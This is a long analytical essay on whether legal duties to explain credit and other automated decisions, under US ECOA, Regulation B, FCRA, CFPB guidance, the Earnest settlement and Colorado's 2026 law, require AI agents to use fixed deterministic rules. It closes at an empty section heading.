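# Do legal duties to explain decisions require AI agents to use fixed rules?

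## What the law asks for and what a deterministic decision layer is

Many laws require lenders, employers and public authorities to tell a person why a decision went against them. AI agents now prepare or make some of those decisions. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as document readers, databases and calculators. How it reached an answer can be hard to reconstruct. One common proposal is to add a deterministic decision layer, a component of fixed, human-written rules that makes the final decision or limits what a learned model may decide. Whether the duties to explain require such a layer depends partly on the wording of each duty and partly on what explanations engineers can extract from a model.

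Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's AI agent opens her payslips, bank statements and credit report, and calculates that she earns $3,400 a month and has $1,600 in monthly debt payments. The lender allows debt payments of up to 43% of income. Hers come to 47%, so the agent refuses the loan and drafts a letter that gives "debt too high relative to income" as the reason. But the agent overlooked the payslips from her second job. She actually earns $4,200 a month, so her debt payments are 38% of her income, which is within the lender's limit.

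The lender's refusal has several true explanations. Her calculated ratio was over the ceiling. The agent missed some documents. The lender set its ceiling at 43% when it could have chosen 50%. The letter gives her the first explanation, but the second is the one she could act on. This case is invented, but agents already handle document review, credit scoring and risk assessment in mortgage lending, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026).

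### Four properties that come apart

People who want fixed rules around an agent usually ask for the result to be "deterministic". They tend to use the word to mean four different properties.

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is rule-based if a person wrote the conditions that decide the case, unlike a learned model, whose behaviour comes from fitting data. It is readable if a person can inspect it and follow the steps from the facts to the result. It is reproducible from records if someone can rerun the stored file a year later and get the same decision the applicant received.

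| System | Deterministic | Rule-based | Readable by a person | Reproducible from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out rule (refuses on one fact alone, such as a recent bankruptcy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the lender kept the fact it used |
| Frozen neural network | Yes | No | No | If the lender kept the inputs and the model version |
| Lottery among eligible applicants | No | Yes | Yes | If the operator kept the random seed |
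| Points scorecard fitted to past loans | Yes | No | Yes | If the lender kept the inputs and the points table |
| Language-model agent, as usually run | No | No | No | Seldom: a log shows what happened, but a second run may differ |

The neural network row causes the most trouble. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that picks a form of support for a student. A network scores five possible actions, including a call from a tutor, a reminder and no action, and the system takes the one with the highest score. The network's weights are fixed, so the same student record always leads to the same action, and in tests the choice never changed between runs. An auditor can therefore replay a decision, but replaying it doesn't show why the network scored one action above the others. Lenders already use learned models to predict defaults, and these also generally return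 the same output for the same input, as Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Next Wave Arrives*. Generative models can give different outputs for the same input because they sample them.

A lottery is the opposite case, because its outcome is random even though a person wrote its rule and anyone can read it. If the rule is "every eligible applicant gets one ticket and we draw fifty," an official can explain to a loser exactly why she lost. The scorecard is a learned model, since its points (so many for five years in a job, so many for a clean payment record) come from fitting data on past loans, but a clerk can add them up by hand.

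The last column of the table contains many conditions because reproducibility depends on the organisation's record-keeping as well as on the system. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) defines a reproducible system as one whose output depends only on its input, its configuration and its release version. A model trained with some randomness can meet this definition if the developer then freezes it, numbers the version and applies it deterministically. A decision made by a simple knock-out rule can be impossible to reproduce in practice if the rule queries a live credit database and nobody saves the result.

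Even a perfectly repeatable decision may not have one true reason to report. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents a system that matches patients to clinical trials using a logic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal conditions. Some values in the solver's answer appear in every solution. Others are only the ones the search happened to find, and a different solver version or a different ordering of the same conditions might produce different ones. The same can happen with lending rules. For example, a policy might require either two years in the job or a guarantor, and an applicant might have neither. A program that reports the first unmet condition will report that she needs more time in her job. If someone reorders the policy, it will report that she needs a guarantor, even though both versions are deterministic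 and readable.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that identical output is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reliability people want from it. It distinguishes identical output from stable probabilities over many runs and from stable meaning, where small changes in the input produce only sensible changes in the answer. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of refusing an applicant and a 45% chance of approving her. If its operator forces it always to give the most likely answer, it will refuse her every time, and the output won't show how close the decision was. It might also approve her if her employer had laid out the payslip differently. That sensitivity to layout is arguably the worse weakness for someone asking whether the lender treated her like other applicants.

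The name "deterministic decision layer" is slightly misleading, because a frozen neural network is also deterministic. The layer differs from the network in that people wrote it and can usually read it.

### Four things a duty may demand

The duties are no more uniform than the systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the legal question as whether a person has a right to an explanation, "and if so of what". In the case of the refused car loan, the lender might owe the applicant any of the following:

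- notice that it used an automated system;
- a description of how the system works in general, for example that it compares income, debts and payment history with the lender's policy;
- the reasons for this decision, for example that her debt payments came to 47% of an income of $3,400;
- a route to contest the decision, which means somebody who will look at her payslips again and can change the result.

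The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding set of principles that governments revised in 2024, covers much the same four things. It asks those who deploy AI to foster a general understanding of their systems, make people aware that they are dealing with one, give plain information on the factors or logic behind an output, and give people adversely affected by an output what they need to challenge it. Only the third is qualified by "where feasible and useful", so governments evidently expected the reasons for a particular output to be the hardest to provide.

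A general description of a system and the reasons for one decision are easy to confuse because both are called explanations. The applicant could read the lender's whole credit policy and never find out that the agent had missed her second job. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes this point about European law, arguing that an overview of a system's logic is of little immediate use for contesting a decision because it leaves out the reasons for that decision. The Alan Turing Institute's teaching material describes the individual kind of explanation as an account, in everyday language, of the reasoning behind one outcome. It adds that where a person made the decision with a model's help, the account should also cover how and why that person reached the judgement.

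Explaining a decision is also separate from letting someone contest it, although the first leads to the second. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a person first has to know about the decision and the process for contesting it, then needs some explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and finally someone has to review the decision. The submissions the study drew on treated explanation as necessary but gave little detail on what it should contain. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the usual technical explanations do not suffice even when they are good. A challenger may need other evidence, such as whether equally accurate models disagree about her case. If half of them would have approved her for a loan, that is a strong argument for a second look, and a list of the factors in the lender's own model would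 not reveal it.

The four demands depend on different properties. Notice requires none of them. A general description requires someone to know how the system is built, whether it follows fixed rules or picks at random. Giving reasons requires a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the decision and not merely plausible ones. A readable system supplies that directly. For an unreadable one, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method that works backwards from the output. Contesting a decision requires records and a reviewer with authority. Determinism is not obviously essential to any of the four, but it makes a stated reason much easier to check. A reviewer can add the missing payslips, change nothing else, and run the system once to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If the system varies from run to run, the reviewer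 has to repeat the test many times and compare approval rates.

### What an agent does, and where rules could sit

TD (2026), the Canadian bank, describes a working mortgage agent that sorts the client's documents by type, extracts the key information and calculates the client's income. The agent then validates the figures against some of the bank's policy requirements, checks consents, searches for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for a human underwriter. TD reports that, in early results, this work takes less than three minutes, down from an average of 15 hours, and is more accurate, but its announcement gives no error rate.

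These steps differ in kind. A language model sorts the documents and extracts numbers from them, and because it samples its output, two runs may differ. A calculator adds up the income, and its total is always right if the numbers entered are right. The figures can be checked against policy in two ways that look alike from the outside. A programmer can write the requirement as a fixed test, or the language model can read the policy document and judge whether the figures meet it.

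Systems also differ in who makes the final decision. Quick and colleagues found that underwriting systems vary in how much they rely on agents for separate tasks, on predictive models for the main assessment and on staff for the final decision. TD keeps a human underwriter, while *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model tuned both to decide mortgage applications and to write the explanations. The model was nearly as accurate as strong conventional models, and underwriters and prospective customers preferred its explanations to an untuned model's for clarity, trust and other qualities. Their preference is evidence that the explanations read well, but not that they accurately describe how the model reached its decisions.

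Yet another model may write the letter. Affirm, a consumer lender, uses generative AI to write refusal notices in more natural language and can adjust them to the customer's tone, according to FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026). A model that only words the notice takes no part in the decision, so it can misstate a reason that was correct when the decision stage produced it.

Some agents also keep a memory. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* summarises a report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which lists learning and memory among the capabilities of agentic systems, alongside planning and acting through tools. An agent that adjusts to feedback may treat Friday's applicant differently from Monday's, even if nobody has released a new version. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* notes that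 the regulator expects agents to increase automated decision-making and to make transparency harder because they are complex.

Fixed rules can apply before the model's judgement, after it, or in place of it. Rules that come first screen the file, for example by rejecting an applicant who is under age or sending back a file with a missing document. Rules that come afterwards limit what follows from the model's score or recommendation, for example by barring any approval above a certain loan size. Rules that replace the model's judgement make the whole decision, and the language model only reads documents and drafts letters.

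*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) offers a general way to describe the second and third arrangements. Its decision layer has a set of possible actions, a context of quantities the system has observed or estimated, and an explicit policy that maps the context to an action. The estimates may be uncertain and may vary, but the policy determines the action. In three experiments, separating the estimates from the choice of action improved task success and let the researchers trace a failure to a bad estimate, a bad policy or bad execution.

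The car loan shows why that tracing matters. The 43% ceiling was a fixed rule used in place of the model. It worked as the lender wrote it, and the reason given for the decision accurately reflected the rule, but that reason was wrong about the applicant because the estimate of her income was wrong. An earlier rule that compared her payslips with the deposits in her bank statements might have caught the error.

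### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the case for a deterministic decision layer is that decisions can't be lawfully explained without fixed rules. On this argument, the law requires true reasons, but a language model's decision comes from weights that nobody can read and a sampling process that may not give the same result twice. The model can write an account of its reasoning, but that account may not match the computation that produced the decision. So nobody can vouch for the reason unless the decision came from a rule somebody wrote beforehand.

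Vandeventer and colleagues come close to this. They argue that language models cannot supply reproducibility by construction, and that needing the usual remedy, a "deterministic shell around the stochastic core", is a sign that the core was the wrong choice. All three have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper describes the kind of system it recommends. Writing about European law, Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, because post-hoc methods merely approximate what a complex model did.

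Neither argument quite supports fixed rules. Vandeventer and colleagues want a different type of learned model, trained on an industry's own numerical records. Douglas's example of an acceptable system is a decision tree for loans, whose branches a person can follow one at a time, and developers ordinarily fit such trees to data. A system can be readable or reproducible without having rules written by hand. Support for requiring handwritten rules would have to come from the wording of a particular law, or from evidence that readable learned models fall short in practice.

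*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues in direct reply that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. It argues that decision-makers control how opaque their model is because they choose it, that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that useful disclosures are often possible even for a model nobody can interpret. Even if that is right, the strong claim has to be tested against each legal duty separately. It could hold under one statute and fail under another, because a useful disclosure may not be the one a statute demands.

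The weak claim, that fixed rules are the cheapest way to comply, is much easier to believe. When a fixed rule refuses an application, the condition that failed is the reason, and the lender does not have to validate a separate method for finding it. But whether rules are cheapest depends on the alternatives. If explainable models give up little accuracy, a learned scorecard may cost no more than a rulebook and decide better. Rules also need upkeep, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks are letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A blunt rule may also refuse applicants whom a more accurate model would have approved, and their losses would not appear in the lender's accounts.

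## Stating the reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, so their duty is a good first test of the strong claim. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. That duty is now in subsection (d) of *Scope of prohibition* (15 U.S.C. § 1691).

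### From the application to the notice

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it takes adverse action, the applicant has a right to the reasons. Adverse action includes revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend substantially the amount requested. The lender can send the reasons in writing straight away, or it can tell the applicant that she may ask for them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally. The statement of reasons is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

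Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation until July 2011, when the Dodd-Frank Act transferred that job to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

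Those two exclusions matter to anyone planning a deterministic decision layer. Suppose a language model gives each applicant a risk score out of 100, and a one-line rule refuses everyone above 60. The only reason the rule provides is "your score was over 60", which is not acceptable under section 1002.9, even though a person wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and it makes the final decision. The lender still has to find out what raised the score. A fixed rule helps with the notice only if the factor it tests, such as a debt ratio or a bankruptcy, is itself a reason the lender can give.

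The duty can also start earlier than a builder might expect. The official commentary to the section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, distinguishes an enquiry from an application by what the lender does. A lender that reviews a consumer's information and explains what she could qualify for may treat the exchange as an enquiry. If it tells her that it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of her bankruptcy, it has refused an application and owes her a notice. A chat assistant on a bank's website could easily do this, and the bank would then owe a notice it hadn't planned to send.

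If a lender can't decide on an application because documents are missing, it may refuse the application as incomplete or write to ask for them. If it had enough information to decide and refused on that basis, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason. An agent's log therefore needs to show whether the agent stopped for lack of information or judged the application on what it had.

### What counts as a reason

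Most of the practical law is in nine numbered comments on section 1002.9(b)(2). The second, which is the most important, requires a faithful explanation, in which the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender refuses an applicant because of her debts, a letter citing her short job history breaks the rule, even if her job history is short.

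According to the first comment, no fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses 300 variables therefore has to rank them. For scoring systems, the fourth comment requires the reasons to be factors the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal factor even if it looks odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which must appear in the notice even if the applicant can't see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan.

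The third comment is much more lenient. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the car-loan case, the letter could therefore give the reason as just "debt relative to income". That would be accurate, because the agent calculated that ratio and the ratio led to the refusal. These comments don't require the lender to print the $3,400 income figure, which would have shown the applicant that the agent had missed her second job. A lender that wants applicants to catch its agent's reading errors has to print the figures it used anyway.

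The fifth comment explains how to choose the reasons when a scoring system has refused someone. It requires no particular method but describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar. Both described methods assume that the score can be divided into an amount for each factor. A points scorecard already lists these amounts, but for most other learned models engineers have to calculate them separately.

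The eighth comment covers knock-out rules, under which a lender automatically refuses applicants because of a factor such as a bankruptcy, a bad history with that lender, or being a minor. The lender must disclose that specific factor. The weak claim, that fixed rules are the cheapest way to comply, is most convincing for knock-out rules.

Many lenders combine methods, however, and the seventh comment requires their reasons to come from the component that the applicant failed. The table applies this to a lender that runs a knock-out rule, then a scorecard, and then has an underwriter or an agent read the file. Treating the agent's reading like an underwriter's is an inference from the commentary.

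| Where the application fails | What the notice must report | What would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rule refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy | The bankruptcy | The weakest scorecard factors |
| The scorecard total is below the pass mark | The scored factors that counted most against her | "Score too low", or a factor the scorecard doesn't use |
| She passes the scorecard, but the underwriter or agent refuses her after reading her bank statements | What the underwriter or agent relied on in the file | Reasons taken from the scorecard |
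| The scorecard neither passes nor fails her, and the later review ends in refusal | Factors from both steps | Factors from one step only |

The third row shows a limit to putting readable rules next to an agent. If the applicant passes the rules but the agent refuses her, the lender must explain the agent's refusal and can't substitute a simpler reason from the rules.

### Credit reports and other outside information

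A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on information from a third party. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them.

These key factors are easy to mistake for the reasons ECOA requires. They explain the credit score, which somebody else usually calculated, while ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision. High card balances may have lowered an applicant's score, for example, while the lender refused her because she had not been employed for long. Her letter should then list both the key factors and the lender's reasons, and the two lists will differ. Under the ninth comment, neither the key factors nor a statement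 that the lender consulted a credit report satisfies ECOA. A language model drafting the letter could well merge the two lists because they look repetitive, which would make a correct notice incorrect.

The FCRA requires less disclosure for outside information that doesn't come from a credit bureau. According to the FCRA commentary quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*, the documentation for a compliance product, the lender need disclose only the nature of the information, such as a history of late rent payments, and need not name the source. A reason specific enough for ECOA also satisfies this FCRA requirement, though the key factors can't replace an ECOA reason.

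Stating the reasons is more complicated when an agent has several tools, because it might learn of the same late rent payment from a credit report, a landlord's emailed reply, or the applicant's own bank statement. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused credit over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. The agent's log therefore has to record the source of each fact as well as the fact itself.

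### Is an agent a scoring system or a judgmental system?

Several of the comments depend on whether the lender used a "credit scoring system" or a "judgmental system", terms that were not written with AI agents in mind. Section 1002.2 of Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically, from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To meet the higher standard of "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must be based on data comparing creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Any system that falls short of this higher standard is judgmental, even if software does all the work.

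How an agent fits depends on its job. If it reads payslips and passes the figures to a scorecard, the scorecard is still the scoring system and the agent is doing data entry. If it reads the file and the credit policy and then decides whether to lend, it looks judgmental, because its standards were not derived from a comparison of good and bad borrowers. A lender could in principle tune a language model on its own repayment records, validate it in the usual way, and call the result a scoring system. The reasons would then have to be factors "actually scored", and it is hard to identify those factors when the input is forty pages of bank statements.

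The sixth comment is the relevant one for an agent that decides by itself, but it ties the reasons to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and here no person made it. One could read the comment literally and conclude that it doesn't apply, or one could treat the agent as the person. The choice probably matters little, because the second comment covers every kind of system and requires the stated reasons to reflect the factors actually considered.

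The main difficulty is proving which reasons led an agent to refuse credit. An agent usually takes in the whole file, so listing everything it reviewed wouldn't identify the principal reasons. A lender can ask an underwriter what decided the case and will generally believe the answer, but it can't rely on an agent's own account in the same way.

The classification also affects how a lender may use age. ECOA lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against her. A lender using a judgmental system is more restricted, and may consider age mainly to assess something else, such as how long the applicant's income is likely to continue. An agent that reads a driving licence will read the date of birth even if the lender doesn't want it to. A fixed step that removes the date before the model reads the file would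 be a sensible precaution, though it is unrelated to explaining the decision.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's view of AI has shifted. In 2020 the director of its fair-lending office wrote in a blog post that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI algorithms. The agency later added a disclaimer warning that the post described the notice requirements incompletely, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's commentary.

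By then the agency had taken a much firmer position. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The circular also notes that Congress hoped the duty to give reasons would discourage lenders from discriminating and help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes in the lender's information. The applicant for the car loan would struggle to correct a mistake with only "debt relative to income" to go on.

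In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations "approximate models" and that a lender using them must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender could still use an unreadable model with a separate explanation method if it could show that the method gave the right reasons. The CFPB doubted that every lender could show this, and did not describe what would count as adequate validation.

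Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, concerned the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms, which lenders had been treating as complete. The CFPB said that a lender must write its own reason if none on the list is accurate and specific, and that a broad label may not be enough. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" probably isn't specific enough. This is compatible with the comment that allows "length of residence", because a lender needn't explain how a factor counted but must name it narrowly enough for the applicant to recognise it.

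On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 (National Consumer Law Center, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). It was one of 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew. A lender should give the 2023 circular no more weight than the 2022 one, since both were the same kind of guidance.

ECOA still requires lenders to give the specific reasons after the withdrawal, because a circular only explains how an agency reads the law, and withdrawing it can't repeal a statute. ECOA has no exception for a lender that finds the reasons hard to work out. Section 1002.9 and its commentary are also still in force, and lenders have a strong reason to follow the CFPB's official interpretations because ECOA protects those who do so in good faith. The notes to the sample forms also support the main point of the 2023 circular, since under them a lender may not simply tick the closest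 reason on the list.

Lenders did lose the endnote, which was the only text in this group to deal with post-hoc explanations by name. A lender now has to infer the need for validation from the requirement that reasons be accurate. That inference seems sound, because a lender that has never checked its explanation method can't know whether its notices are true.

An amendment to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 doesn't appear to have changed the notice duty. It changed discrimination law by removing disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*, a company newsletter, describes this in its title as a theory that federal law "dropped". A month after the amendment took effect, the CFPB's commentary to section 1002.9 still had the wording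 that the 2022 circular quoted. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, still included the sample forms for that section in late August.

### The Earnest settlement

A state case illustrates how notices can go wrong. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement agreement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, so no court has tested them.

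Earnest called the three stages of its process prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. The first two included knock-out rules. The company's models scored applicants to recommend approval or refusal and, for approved applicants, an interest rate. Until 2018 underwriters could in practice override both, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. The policy included a five-page list of factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them.

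Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard. People at the company chose variables and weights that they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the average loan default rate at a given college. The attorney general alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions.

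The clearest allegation concerned a knock-out rule. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. It refused them at the prescreen stage, before they could submit a full application, and without considering whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

For the notice, an Earnest employee who refused an application had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, such as the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and type of degree. If the real reason wasn't there, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and the file then went to an employee, who had to work out why the model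 that made the decision had refused the applicant, without being able to see how that model worked.

Only the last of these failures comes from a model that people couldn't read. The scorecard was readable, and people had chosen its weights. The green-card rule was fully deterministic and could have produced a faithful reason, but the attorney general objected to the rule itself. The drop-down menu was also fixed and written by people, and it made the notices false because nobody had updated it to match the models. A lender that uses fixed reason codes to explain an AI agent's refusals could easily repeat this mistake, since the agent can refuse someone for a reason that no one had thought to list.

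The terms require Earnest to adopt methods "to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting". It must also be able to validate every reason on every individual notice, which is stricter than checking that an explanation method works on average. For each application, it has to keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must run annual fair-lending tests on its knock-out rules, keep an inventory of every threshold and the dates it was in use, and name a person responsible for the rules. Earnest also had to stop using school rank, the Cohort Default Rate and the green-card rule.

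The attorney general alleged that underwriters had so much discretion that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes, and that this was unfair or deceptive under state consumer-protection law. This allegation bears on determinism more directly than anything in ECOA. It concerned human underwriters, but an AI agent that refuses an applicant on one run and approves her on the next would create the same pattern, and the same argument might apply. If so, a lender could send an accurate notice after every refusal and still face a claim that its decisions were arbitrary.

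Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, so the Cohort Default Rate allegation would be harder to bring under federal law today, though Massachusetts also relied on its own statute. The allegations about notices didn't depend on disparate impact. Some federal officials still worry about such variables, and PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that a lender's use of rent and job records can amount to unfair lending by proxy. A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason could therefore be specific and faithful even if the factor it names is open to challenge.

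### No required technology

None of these texts requires a lender to use a particular type of technology. ECOA's duty to give reasons applies to adverse actions whether a person or a machine took them. The commentary mentions credit scoring, judgmental evaluation and automatic denial only to specify where the reasons must come from, and it permits all three. The closest thing to a technological requirement is the clause on interpretable models in the Earnest settlement, but it binds only one company, and a learned scorecard would probably satisfy it. The strong claim is therefore incorrect as a reading of the law here. A lender may let an agent refuse applicants without any fixed rules if the lender can show which factors produced each refusal.

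Bank supervisors have given lenders little help with that condition. In April 2026 the banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk, known as SR 26-2, but left out generative and agentic AI, as the advocacy group Better Markets (2026) complained to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. The group later criticised an AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, arguing that it ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Better Markets holds that a model isn't ready for use if the lender can't explain a refusal. That is close to what the withdrawn circular said, and it is still a fair reading of the statute.

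## Explaining automated decisions under the Colorado and California rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds only lenders, so it doesn't help a man whom an AI agent turns down for an apartment. Colorado's new law also covers landlords, employers, insurers, schools, health care and public benefits. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and it mostly imposes a duty to explain decisions. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, a memo by the law firm Davis Polk, lists the requirements the legislature dropped from the earlier act, including impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

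### Rule engines fall inside the definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology". It defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Because the definition doesn't mention learning, it covers both a neural network and a fixed rule that refuses every applicant who earns under $3,000 a month. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, by contrast, excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

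The Colorado law's exemptions don't cover rule engines. They cover calculators, databases and a few other tools, and spreadsheets only if a person has to analyse them and they use no machine learning. In one example from the attorney general's August 2026 draft rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a home buyer loses a grant because her income is above a $75,000 limit. The draft treats the system that applied the limit as covered technology.

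Adding a layer of fixed decision rules could bring a system under the statute. The statute exempts a tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so an agent that only summarises bank statements for a letting manager may be exempt. If the landlord adds a rule that marks each file "pass" or "fail", the tool produces a classification, and the exemption probably no longer applies.

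The main duties arise only when the output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or constraining. Trivial and clerical uses don't count. A fixed rule that bars an agent from approving certain applicants can fairly be described as "constraining".

### What the statute gives a refused person

A deployer, meaning the business that uses the system, must give notice before the system influences a decision. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send:

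- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it;
- a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them.

One of those rights is to correct factual mistakes in the data, though not opinions, predictions or scores. Another is to have meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. A manager who knows only that the agent recommended refusal can't meet this requirement, even if she has authority to change the decision.

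### Where the duty to give reasons comes from

The statute doesn't include reasons in its list of required disclosures. A landlord could arguably comply by writing that an automated system scored the application and an employee relied on the score. The August draft closed this gap, but the department has since adopted a revised and renumbered version, so a deployer should check the draft's wording against the adopted version before building a template.

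The draft required the principal reasons "with specificity". As in federal credit law, citing the deployer's internal standards was not enough, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. The draft also went further than the federal notice rules. If a reason rested on an inference, the deployer had to identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that rejected someone because it had inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and address would have to tell her so. If a reason rested on a score, the deployer had to disclose the score and the data behind it, for example 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score. The deployer also had to name any factor that led to an automatic denial and, if information was missing, say what it would need to decide.

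Two further paragraphs come closest to the claim that lawful explanation needs fixed rules. A deployer does not comply if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or can't accurately explain the principal reasons. Like the CFPB's withdrawn circular, these paragraphs still allow a learned model if the deployer can establish the reasons for the decision.

Industry groups dispute the attorney general's power to ask for this much. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), from a securities industry association, argues that the paragraphs on inferences, scores, automatic denials and missing information exceed the authority the statute grants. The argument has some force because the legislature named the federal credit statutes in the same section but didn't copy their requirement to give reasons. But the legislature also asked for rules that give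 people "meaningful and understandable information", and it is hard to describe a system's role in a refusal without saying what the system counted against the person. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) also cites a provision that gives the attorney general discretion to make rules on the whole law. The attorney general seems to have the stronger argument, at least on principal reasons.

An opposing comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people should get the grounds of a decision and not just categories of data. A tenant given only categories, for example, would learn that the landlord looked at his rental history, but not that two late payments counted against him.

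Deployers who buy their systems will need help from the developer. The statute requires developers to supply the information a deployer reasonably needs for its disclosures, and to tell the deployer if they withhold any. The draft adds that developers "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the reasoning and primary factors behind an output. A company that builds a product on another company's language model would have to get the model maker's documentation and pass it on.

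But a model maker isn't a developer under the statute if someone builds its model into a covered system without the maker's knowledge. A landlord that assembles its own agent from a general-purpose model may therefore receive no instructions. The statute excuses a deployer from giving details such as the version number when the developer hasn't supplied them. It doesn't excuse the deployer from describing the system's role, so the landlord would have to work that out for itself.

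### The adopted rules and the lawsuit

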